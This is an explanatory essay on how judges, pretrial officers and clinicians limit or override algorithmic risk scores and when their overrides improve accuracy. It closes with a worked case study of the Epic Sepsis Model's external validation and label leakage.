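# Expert overrides of algorithms: safeguard or obstacle as AI surpasses professionals

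## What is buffering, and why do professionals do it?

Courts, hospitals, newsrooms and welfare offices now give many of their professionals an algorithm's output along with the case, such as a risk score, a ranking or a suggested decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe how various jurisdictions use, pilot or debate such tools for pretrial release, sentencing and parole, in the hope of making decisions more consistent and reducing human error. The output is usually advice, so the professional still makes the decision and can decline to follow it.

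For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 American judges who hold pretrial hearings. In these hearings, which last about five minutes, a judge decides whether a newly arrested person waits for trial in jail or at liberty. The judge receives a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Garcia, described a 62-year-old in court over 0.1 gram of crack cocaine. The score was high, and pretrial staff recommended the strictest conditions or electronic monitoring. Garcia refused because, in the judge's view, the score reflected little more than a long criminal record. Months later, Esthappan watched Garcia override a low score. The defendant faced a battery charge involving an extended magazine, which lets a gun hold more ammunition than usual, and Garcia interrupted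 the public defender to order detention.

Rulings like these are examples of what Angèle Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford, calls buffering, which is anything professionals do to limit an algorithm's effect on their work. *Algorithms in practice* (2017) compared web journalists with legal professionals. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice*, Christin studied five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, and then four criminal courts, three American and one French. The newsrooms had software that counted each article's visitors and the time they spent reading, while the courts had scores that estimated the risk of reoffending. These tools have little in common, and the stakes are far higher in court, yet Christin found much the same habits in both places. It is therefore hard to explain buffering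 by the faults of any one tool.

### Three strategies and the gap they leave

Christin names three buffering strategies: foot-dragging, gaming and open critique.

In foot-dragging, the quiet form of buffering, professionals ignore the tool, put off using it, or glance at it and move on. A writer told Christin about having access to all the traffic statistics but choosing not to look because they were stressful.

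Gaming means steering the algorithm's output. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed pretrial officers, the staff who compute risk scores before a hearing. One said that when a defendant is near the line between a recommendation to release and one to detain, the officer goes back and changes the entries on employment and drug history to see whether the recommendation flips. If it does, the officer sometimes keeps the change, depending on whether it seems legitimate.

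Open critique means disputing the tool aloud. A former prosecutor told Christin that an output is only as good as its input, and that the input was controversial. Critique at least lets others respond to the disagreement. Foot-dragging leaves hardly any trace, and gaming creates a misleading record because the judge who later reads the score cannot see that an officer adjusted it.

Christin calls the result decoupling, a gap between an algorithm's intended and actual effects. The idea goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), a founding work in the sociology of organisations. Meyer and Rowan argued that schools, hospitals and public agencies adopt many rules, programmes and technologies because the outside world regards them as proper and modern, whether or not they help with the work. These general rules often fit particular cases badly. Strict enforcement would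 expose the poor fit, so the organisation keeps its official structure, lets staff do what each case requires, and avoids checking whether the two match.

In Meyer and Rowan's account, the organisation shields its official structure from the mess of actual work. Christin somewhat reverses this, describing journalists and lawyers who shield their work from the official instrument. Both can happen in the same courtroom. Most of the hearings Esthappan observed opened with the judge announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, the same judges said they were ruling "despite" it and decided as they saw fit. This lets the court go on claiming to be scientific while the judge still controls the decision. Meyer and Rowan declined to say whether decoupling is good or bad on the whole. They thought it can hide ineffective work but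 can also sustain the good faith on which an organisation runs.

### Overrides, and tools that nobody uses

An override is a decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation in a particular case. In Virginia's formal version, a pretrial officer who wants a defendant detained when the state's tool recommends release enters that view in the case system and writes the court a short paragraph of reasons. (Riley uses "override" more broadly, for every way officers shape a score, including tampering.) An officer who reads the recommendation, finds a reason against it and records that reason has still taken the tool into account. Buffering reduces the tool's influence across cases. The line between overriding and buffering is not sharp. Garcia gave a reason for each ruling, but if a judge cites scores that agree with a view already formed and dismisses the others, the scores have very little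 effect on the rulings. Esthappan found this selective use in all four courts in the study.

Rules meant to limit overrides can also make them harder to detect. Under Virginia's guidelines, officers should override no more than 15 percent of recommendations. Some officers therefore leave the recommendation unchanged and add a written account of aggravating or mitigating circumstances, which can influence the judge just as much as an override but does not count toward the limit.

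Other professionals disregard a tool for reasons unrelated to protecting their work from it. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 Pennsylvania judges about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. Only two consulted it regularly, and neither could recall a case in which it had mattered. Many of the rest barely knew what it was. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the sentencing form, and one telephoned a supervising judge mid-interview, not believing that the county had such a tool. The training campaign had coincided with the start of the pandemic. The tool also did little. For defendants at low or high risk, it printed the words "Additional Information" as a prompt to order a background report, and the judges already had settled habits about ordering those.

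Fatigue can produce the same record of non-use, so a low rate of use is poor evidence of resistance. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial in which emergency doctors used an accurate system less as they tired. High compliance is also poor evidence of agreement, because some workers would override if they could. In *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a nurse who is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences spends a week looking for anyone on the staff with the power to override the scheduling software, and then works the shift.

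Pruss calls the Pennsylvania judges' conduct algorithm aversion, meaning any reluctance to follow algorithmic recommendations. The term is more useful in its narrower sense of preferring human judgment to an algorithm even when the algorithm is more accurate. Judges show aversion in this sense if they go by instinct after seeing good evidence that a tool forecasts missed court dates better than judges do, but not if they ignore a useless tool.

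### The motives

Some professionals buffer because they know the case and may have private information, meaning relevant facts that the algorithm lacks. The extended magazine is an example, because the risk scores Garcia saw did not account for weapons. In the crack cocaine case, however, Garcia was mostly disputing the weight of facts the tool already had, since age, current charge and prior record were inputs to the tools in all four courts. That is harder to justify. The tool derives its weights from many past cases, and a judge who reweighs the same facts by experience needs some reason to think that experience is the better guide. Knowing the case can improve on the algorithm only when the expert has something to add and weighs it well.

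Doubts about the data are often better founded than outsiders might expect. Virginia's tool scores a defendant without a job as a higher risk. One officer told Riley that the threshold for counting as employed was 20 hours of work a week, while a colleague in the same agency put it at 30 and excluded odd jobs. The state's manual counts past drug treatment as a sign of drug abuse without specifying how far back "the past" goes. Two defendants with identical lives can therefore get different scores. Some of Pruss's judges also worried that records of arrests and convictions reflect the bias of the policing that produced them. Others accepted that the tools had biases but thought them still better than human biases. Those judges had a point, because a judge who throws out a doubtful score is left with a police report and a few minutes of argument, which are not clean evidence either. In some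 of Esthappan's courts, the defendant often has no lawyer. Several of the judges who distrusted the scores relied on them anyway when time ran short.

Another motive is concern about who takes the blame. A pretrial officer told Riley that they always recommended against bond in rape cases, whatever the tool recommended, so that a judge would have to order any release. One agency printed a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendation was automatic and reflected nobody's professional opinion. Fear of blame is reasonable in people whose names go on the decision, but it is lopsided. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may read about it in the newspaper, while nobody hears about the defendant who was jailed but would have returned to court without trouble. This fear can also lead professionals to use the algorithm as support. A judge told Esthappan about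 citing the score to justify a release that the victim opposed.

In medicine, the law leaves part of this question open. On September 30, 2026, California's governor vetoed AB 2575, a bill on protection for clinicians who override decision-support software and responsibility when they do not. Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that California law still leaves professional judgment with the clinician, but the protections for disagreeing with an algorithm failed. A clinician in that position has reason to be cautious about both overriding the software and following it.

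About half of Pruss's judges objected that a score leaves out the defendant's humanity, meaning the personal history they thought a sentence should reflect. Riley found a more specific version of this objection. Risk tools define danger as a new arrest or a missed court date, but one officer also considered danger to the defendant, and recommended jail for homeless daily heroin users who, in the officer's view, might otherwise die. Another officer might send the same person to drug counselling, so appealing to values does not settle what to do. But values are the one motive that better prediction does not address, because even a perfect forecast of rearrest would not cover the overdose this officer feared.

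Brayne and Christin (2021), in *Technologies of crime prediction*, studied police officers and legal professionals and traced their resentment of predictive algorithms to fears of closer surveillance by managers and of deskilling, the loss of a professional's own ability through reliance on a tool. One of Pruss's judges spoke of having been "elected to be a judge, not a robot." That is a serious argument, since voters and legislatures give the decision to a person. The judges' opinions of themselves are less persuasive. Nine told Pruss that judges dislike taking instructions, but none of the nine thought this applied to them; seven considered their own sentencing better than their colleagues'. Pruss doubts that fear for the job explains how Pennsylvania judges responded to the tool, because nobody there was using it to monitor them, most reported complying with sentencing guidelines, and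 many wanted more data than it supplied.

Professionals need an opportunity to buffer as well as a motive. Christin (2020), in *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, reports that police and court staff had similar fears, but that police departments, being more hierarchical, applied their algorithms more strictly than the courts did.

### What buffering might protect

Defenders of professional discretion tend to conflate three things that buffering could protect. The first is accuracy, if the professional catches the tool's mistakes. The second is values and accountability, if the professional weighs considerations that the score omits and can explain the decision. The third is the profession itself, including its autonomy, standing and jobs. The same practice can protect one of these and harm another.

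In Virginia, for example, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that they found the judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Youth does predict reoffending, and Pennsylvania's tool adds five points, on a scale that runs to 18, for defendants under 21 and none for those over 49. Courts have also long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and the Virginia judges gave up some predictive accuracy to protect that value. Pruss notes that they spared young people the longer sentences that strict use of the tool would have brought. But with the same discretion, the judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

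Accountability can suffer even when the decision is right. The officer who adjusts the entries on drug history may reach a fairer result for that defendant, but the judge, the defence and anyone who later evaluates the tool will mistake the altered score for a real one. Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive tools push discretion into less visible parts of an organisation, where fewer people can question it. A written override takes the officer a paragraph and avoids most of this problem.

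Of the three, accuracy is the easiest to measure. Researchers often report it as the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given pairs of defendants in which one missed court and the other did not, a tool with an AUC of 0.7 gives the higher score to the one who missed court in 70 of 100 pairs. The AUC measures how well the tool ranks people on whatever outcome its designers chose. A high AUC is therefore a good reply to a judge who doubts the forecasts, but it doesn't address a judge's objection that the court should be asking about something else.

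Professionals can also show automation bias, which means deferring to a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Aranzazu Vinas, Fernando Blanco and Helena Matute tested this in two online experiments with 223 doctors. Khusainov (2026) described the experiments for the Russian outlet Medical Insider. An AI system classified fictional patients by how well they would supposedly respond to a new drug, and after each decision the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered. Many kept following the system's classifications even after these results had shown them to be wrong.

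Nominal sign-off is formal human approval given without enough scrutiny to catch an error. One judge in Esthappan's study described arriving in court in a hurry, opening the file and going straight to the score. A judge who signed an order after only that glance would be performing what Meyer and Rowan called ceremonial inspection, and any mistake in the score would carry over into the order.

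## When does an override improve on the algorithm?

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. A clinician reads a person's file, perhaps interviews the person, and forms a judgment. The statistical method applies a formula or table built from past cases. Meehl collected about 20 studies that had tried both methods on the same people, and in nearly all of them the formula did as well as the clinician or better. In one of the book's comparisons, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, counsellors predicted college grades no better than a formula did, even though they had more data on each student.

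Meehl also described a case in which a person should override the formula. An equation gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare for the equation to include, yet this one settles the question. The doctor's private information is unusually good because it is easy to check and outweighs everything in the formula combined. Most reasons for overriding are weaker. Judge Garcia's knowledge of the extended magazine, for instance, hardly settled whether that defendant would have come back to court.

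Decades of further studies mostly supported Meehl. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled the studies on human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction, meaning prediction by any formal rule, was on average about 10 percent more accurate than clinical prediction. Depending on the analysis, it did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies. In his 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes, Meehl counted 136 studies and put those that favoured the clinician at no more than 5 percent. That leaves about half the studies close to a tie, so the formula was often not much more accurate than the clinician, though a tie still favours the formula because it costs less.

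Studies in this tradition usually had the clinician and the formula predict separately, so they show which of the two should decide alone. They don't test overrides, where an expert sees the formula's answer first and departs from it only occasionally. That expert could in principle outperform both the formula and a clinician working alone.

### Noise and bias

An expert can know more than a formula and still predict worse, partly because people are inconsistent. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as unwanted variability in judgments, such as when two doctors in the same city give identical patients different diagnoses, or when one doctor decides differently in the morning and the afternoon. They define bias as the average error. Sibony illustrates the difference with a kitchen renovation in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. Everyone underestimates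 how long the renovation will take, which is bias, and everyone's estimate is different, which is noise.

For numerical estimates, the mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared, as Kahneman explained to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. Suppose the kitchen takes ten weeks, and the estimates average seven with a standard deviation of four. The mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. Removing the optimistic bias would reduce it to 16, while getting everyone to agree on seven weeks, which is still wrong, would reduce it to 9.

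People tend to underestimate the noise in their own organisation. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent on the same case, but they actually differed by about 55 percent. An algorithm given the same inputs returns the same output, so it has none of this noise, though it may well be biased, especially if its makers trained it on biased human judgments.

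An override replaces a consistent output with a human judgment, which brings back noise if it depends on who is on duty or how their day has gone. Something similar happened with the American federal sentencing guidelines, which date from 1984 and became advisory in 2005. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise then returned to roughly its earlier level and that the judges were happier. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that their sentences got better. However, the guidelines were rules rather than a predictive model, and a judge might call some of the variation individual justice.

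Noise is also invisible in any single decision. A hospital that reviews its overrides one at a time may find a plausible reason for each and never notice that another doctor would have accepted the same output. Kahneman and Sibony recommend a noise audit, in which many professionals judge the same written case and the organisation measures how much their judgments differ. This can be done without knowing the right answer. But because everyone works from the same file, the audit can't measure the value of what a doctor learns at the bedside.

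### The condition for a yes/no decision

Many of the decisions at issue have only two possible answers, such as release or detain, treat or don't treat, and for these it is easier to count errors than to square them. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. An expert reviews every output, rejecting a share h of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones. Because there are only two answers, rejecting a wrong output always gives the right decision (a corrective override), and rejecting a right output always gives a wrong one. After review, the errors consist of the wrong outputs that the expert let through and the right outputs that the expert overturned:

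final error = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

The AI alone has an error of e. Review improves on that when the errors it removes, eh, outnumber the errors it adds, (1 − e)f. Rearranged, the condition is

h/f > (1 − e)/e

Overrides improve on the algorithm only if the expert is sufficiently more likely to reject a wrong output than a right one. The ratio of those two likelihoods has to exceed the number of right outputs for every wrong one. If the AI errs in 10 percent of cases, there are nine right outputs for each wrong one, so the expert has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one.

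Take an expert who rejects 60 percent of wrong outputs and 10 percent of right ones, which sounds like a useful colleague. In 1,000 cases:

| AI error rate | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overturned | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 180 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 19% |
| 10% | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 13% |
| 2% | 12 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 10.6% |

The expert is equally skilled in every row, but the overrides remove more than a third of the errors with the weakest AI and multiply them by five with the strongest. Overrides break even when the AI's error rate is one in seven, or about 14 percent. At an error rate of 2 percent, they reduce errors only if the ratio h/f exceeds 49, so an expert who still caught 60 percent of the wrong outputs would have to reject less than about 1.2 percent of the right ones. Even an expert who caught every mistake would do net harm by rejecting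 more than about 2 percent of the right outputs.

For this expert, the formula reduces to a final error rate of 0.1 + 0.3e, where e is the AI's error rate. The final error rate therefore cannot fall below 10 percent, however accurate the AI becomes, unless the expert reviews differently. When the AI's error rate falls from 10 to 2 percent, it makes 80 fewer errors per 1,000 cases, but the reviewed decisions contain only 24 fewer.

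None of this is obvious to an expert deciding what to do about an output that looks wrong. The chance that the output really is wrong is eh/(eh + (1 − e)f). Vrieze's *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* gives this formula for the positive predictive value of a test, the probability that someone who tests positive has the disorder. Here the "test" is the expert's suspicion and the "disorder" is an AI error. In the three rows of the table, the suspicion is correct 72, 40 and 11 percent of the time, and an override improves on the algorithm only when the figure is above half. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that Meehl and Rosen observed in 1955 that their fellow psychologists tended to confuse how often people with a condition show a sign with how often people who show the sign have the condition. A doctor who trusts their overrides because they remember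 catching most of the AI's mistakes may be making the same error.

A sensible expert would presumably override less as the AI got better. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem. Both h and f depend on how well the expert can tell wrong outputs from right ones and on how suspicious an output must look before the expert rejects it. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. Raising the threshold for rejection lowers both h and f, but in the standard model f falls faster, so the ratio of h to f improves.

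We can calculate the effect of a stricter threshold if we assume, as textbooks usually do, that the suspicion aroused by right and wrong outputs follows two bell curves of equal width. If the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, the best policy for the expert in the table is to reject about 4 percent of wrong outputs and about one right output in 2,000. In 10,000 cases, that corrects about eight of the 200 errors and adds about five new ones, leaving 197. The review no longer adds errors overall, but the expert has to read 10,000 cases to remove three. Better information helps more than a stricter threshold. If the expert could see something like a broken leg in just a tenth of the AI's errors, and never mistook anything else for one, the total would fall to 180.

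### When some errors cost more than others

The calculation so far counts a missed AI error and a wrongful override as equally bad. If the missed error costs k times as much, the expert needs

h/f > (1 − e)/(ke)

At a 2 percent error rate, the threshold falls from 49 to 49/k. The expert in the table, whose ratio is 6, therefore does more good than harm once k exceeds about 8. It could easily be that high for a radiologist checking scans that the AI has cleared, since a missed tumour may be fatal and a wrongful override leads to another scan.

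When the same radiologist dismisses something the AI has flagged, the risk is reversed, because a wrong override now means a missed tumour. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) separates the harms of the two kinds of error for a similar reason. In its hiring example, the errors are rejecting a good applicant and hiring a bad one. Suppose that missing a tumour is ten times as bad as an unnecessary scan and that the AI is wrong in 2 percent of outputs of each kind. The bar is then 4.9 for overriding an all-clear and 490 for overriding an alarm. In practice the gap is usually smaller, because when tumours are rare, a much larger share of alarms than of all-clears is false. There is still a fair case for letting reviewers add warnings more freely than they remove them.

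High stakes, however, are a weaker argument for review than they seem. If missing a tumour is much worse than a false alarm, the hospital can set the AI to flag more scans, which adds caution without adding the radiologist's inconsistency. Review should therefore be compared with an AI already adjusted for the harm each type of error causes, and the radiologist can improve on that AI only by contributing information it lacks.

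Whether an override improves on the algorithm also depends on whose k is used. McLaughlin and Spiess allow the manager who makes the decision to have different preferences from the company that supplies the algorithm. A judge who fears blame gives great weight to a bad release and little to a needless detention. By that judge's k, the overrides may be excellent, however much they harm the defendants.

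### Where h and f come from

The formula treats h and f as fixed traits of the expert, but they depend a good deal on how the work is organised. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two procedures across ten datasets in which the AI was right 77 percent of the time. In one, people made a choice, saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. In the other, a person and the AI decided separately, and an independent second person broke any tie. When the AI's advice was wrong and contradicted their first choice, the advised people rejected it 80 percent of the time. The tiebreakers rejected wrong AI decisions only 47 percent of the time, but their procedure was more accurate overall, because the advised people also stuck to their own answers when the AI was right, and it was right far more often than it was wrong. An organisation that judged its reviewers only by how many AI errors they caught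 would have picked the less accurate procedure.

(The 80 percent is not quite h. It leaves out cases in which the person had made the same mistake as the AI, and in those there was no disagreement to prompt an override.)

Showing people an AI's leading answers can help them recognise when it is right without clearly helping them correct it when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, and some of them saw the AI's two leading answers. Seeing those answers raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right. On the 76 questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been chance, though a modest real benefit is still possible given so few questions.

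McLaughlin and Spiess designed recommendations to account for how people respond to them. Each subject made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions, and different subjects received recommendations from different algorithms. The best decisions came from people using an algorithm built on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. These decisions were better than those of unassisted people and those of the best algorithm alone.

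The rates can also shift in either direction as the AI improves. If developers remove the blunders first, the remaining errors will be subtle, and the expert may share them. If h falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and f stays the same, the break-even error rate rises from 14 to 25 percent, so the expert stops being useful sooner as the AI improves. But an AI that handles ordinary cases very well may still make bizarre mistakes that any nurse would notice. An expert who caught 90 percent of such mistakes and rejected only 1 percent of right outputs would cut a 2 percent error rate to about 1.2 percent. Experts may also become less vigilant when a system is nearly always right. If an expert stops checking altogether, h and f are both zero, and the final error rate is the AI's own. Field data are needed to show how good overrides are in practice.

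### What an average hides

An AI's error rate is an average over cases, and the errors may bunch together. Suppose that an AI errs in 1 percent of cases for 50 weeks of the year, but in 27 percent for the other two weeks, after a laboratory starts to report a result in new units. Its error rate for the year is 2 percent. If the expert from the table reviewed every case all year, the rate would rise to 10.6 percent. Reviewing cases only in the two bad weeks would lower it from 2 percent to about 1.7 percent.

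Even when most overrides are wrong, their frequency can help a hospital notice the bad weeks. This expert would reject about 10 percent of outputs in an ordinary week and about 23 percent in a bad one. A hospital could log these objections and investigate when the rate jumps, without letting each one change a decision.

The AI's own confidence can serve a similar purpose. The AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 low-confidence questions. For yes/no decisions with that error rate, h/f would only have to exceed about 0.6, and a coin toss would improve on the AI. An expert whose overrides add errors when reviewing every case may therefore still be useful for the cases where the AI is least confident.

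If an expert overrides the AI at every disagreement, comparing their average accuracy is enough to tell whether the overrides help, because the final error rate is the expert's own. If the expert is more selective, the comparison reveals little. Suppose that in 1,000 cases a doctor would be wrong 50 times and the AI 20 times, with five of those mistakes in common. They disagree in 60 cases, and the doctor is right in 15 of them. Overriding the AI in only those 15 cases would cut its errors from 20 to 5, while overriding it in all 60 would raise them to 50.

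The doctor's confidence is a poor way to pick out the overrides that improve on the algorithm. Suppose the doctor felt 95 percent sure in every one of the 1,000 cases. That confidence was accurate overall, since the doctor was right 950 times. But in the 60 cases where the AI disagreed, the only ones where an override was possible, the doctor was right one time in four. The AI's disagreement is evidence that the doctor may be wrong, and the 95 percent figure doesn't take it into account.

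*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) examines fixed rules for combining the probabilities that two or more parties give for a yes/no question, such as averaging them, taking a majority vote or trusting whoever is most confident. It assumes that each party is calibrated, meaning that among the cases to which a party gives 70 percent, the answer is yes 70 percent of the time. The paper proves that any such rule will, in some settings, be less accurate than the least accurate party working alone, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party. The only safe departure from always following the AI is to follow the expert when the expert is completely certain, as in Meehl's broken-leg case, because a calibrated expert who is certain is right.

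The theorem shows that calibrated confidence can't guarantee that overrides help. It concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a particular hospital's overrides do harm. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that make it possible to combine judgments successfully in other settings. The first is independence, as when many jurors who each lean towards the truth vote without influencing one another. People and algorithms often learn from the same records, so nobody can assume that their judgments are independent. The second is knowledge of how the parties' judgments relate to each other and to the outcomes, which has to come from data. To find out whether its doctors should override the AI, a hospital needs to know, for the same patients, what the AI recommended, what the doctor thought and what turned out to be true.

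## When did clinicians' distrust of a deployed model prove right?

Clinicians' distrust of a model should count as right only if the model was worse than its maker claimed, their reason for doubt matched its actual flaw, and acting on that doubt avoided harm. A study finding that the model is inaccurate is not enough, because someone who distrusts every new tool will also be right about the bad ones. The harm condition matters because an inaccurate tool can still be better than none. It is also the hardest to check, since hospitals rarely know what would have happened if staff had followed the alerts they ignored.

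### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Early antibiotics improve the odds of survival, but the first signs are vague and clinicians sometimes miss them. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use health-record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that reads each patient's record every 20 minutes and gives a sepsis score from 0 to 100. The software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

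Nobody independent had checked the performance of Epic's sepsis prediction model when Karandeep Singh, a physician at Michigan, began to chair the committee that oversees machine learning in the university's health system. Singh became curious about vendors that disclosed so little about their tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. In 2021, Singh, Andrew Wong and other colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The model's AUC was 0.63.

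At the threshold Michigan used, a score of 6, the model set off alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18 percent. Of these, 843 (12 percent) involved sepsis. The model missed another 1,709 cases, or 67 percent of all sepsis cases.

Even a correct alert helps only if the clinicians have not already acted. The study counted antibiotics as timely if the patient received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183 had not received timely antibiotics. They make up 7 percent of all the sepsis cases, and they are the ones in which an alert had the most to add. The study also found that 60 percent of the patients the model missed received timely antibiotics anyway, which is enough to fill in the rest:

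| Patients with sepsis | Timely antibiotics | Late or no antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged | 660 | 183 |
| Model missed | about 1,025 | about 684 |
| Share flagged | 39% | 21% |

The model was nearly twice as likely to flag patients whom clinicians treated promptly as patients they treated late or not at all. Only about one in 38 alerts was for a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

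Epic disputed the study, arguing that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid-response team that wants to flag many possible cases, and that doctors and nurses would need a higher one (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic's argument is a reasonable reply to the complaint about false alarms, although a higher threshold would miss more cases. It doesn't address the AUC of 0.63, which does not depend on the threshold.

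Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. At ten minutes each, 38 checks take a little over six hours of nursing time, which many hospitals would gladly spend to get antibiotics sooner to one patient with sepsis. But this assumes that the nurse checks each patient only once. The model keeps producing scores, and if staff had re-examined patients whenever the score was high, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours.

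### Label leakage

Epic's figures differed from Michigan's largely because the two defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company had in essence built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

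This is a form of label leakage, in which the data a model uses to make a prediction contains traces of the answer. A doctor who suspects sepsis takes a blood culture and orders antibiotics, and the orders go into the patient's record. Because the model uses antibiotics as an input, its score rises, and the doctor receives an alert about a patient already under treatment. In a retrospective test the prediction can count as a success, because the patient did have sepsis.

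*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of the model's accuracy came from this, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. For each of several cut-offs, the researchers took every patient's highest score before that point and measured how well these scores separated the 3,766 patients with sepsis from the others.

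| Scores used | AUC | Share of alerts that were right | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any sign of testing or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The signs of testing or treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). The blood culture mattered most. Using only the scores from before a doctor ordered a culture lowered the AUC to 0.53, little better than guessing, while using only those from before an order for fluids gave an AUC of 0.61. Doctors may order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, and Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some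 of the model's data probably encode that suspicion.

Leakage may not explain the whole drop. Predicting sepsis before anyone has ordered a test is harder for any model, because the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no access to clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell over the same interval, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of Epic's loss might have occurred without leakage. The cause hardly matters to a clinician, since neither model could identify the patients whom nobody yet suspected of having sepsis.

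In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version of the model in two county emergency departments, where it detected 14.7 percent of cases and gave a median warning of zero minutes.

Still, an alert that repeats what a doctor suspects may prompt the doctor to act sooner. In 2024 an Epic spokesperson defended the model in Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*), saying that organisations with other workflows had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44 percent and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. The mortality figure is weak because it compares patients before and after the alert was introduced, and Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point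 out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the study found its patients through billing codes. If staff became more aware of sepsis and diagnosed milder cases, mortality per case would have fallen even if treatment had not improved.

The claim about faster antibiotics has better support because one team that installed Epic's alert randomised about 600 patients to two groups over five months, as the team describes in AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*. This is apparently the study that Epic (2021) publicised, in which patients got antibiotics faster and had better outcomes. The team had studied every step of the response to suspected sepsis, and it considers process and people more important than the tool. So the alert could be useful even if the model was a poor predictor, at least where staff had an organised way to respond.

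### What the nurses had noticed

In April 2020, 14 months before the Michigan validation appeared, the university paused the sepsis alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. This is the best evidence that clinicians distrusted the model before researchers did. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later found, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, that the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent between three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The total number of alerts rose by 43 percent, even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients.

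The nurses' complaint fits these counts. It is less clear whether the extra alerts were wrong, because Wong and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy in those weeks. The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been justified. Even correct alerts can be a burden when a ward has no one free to respond.

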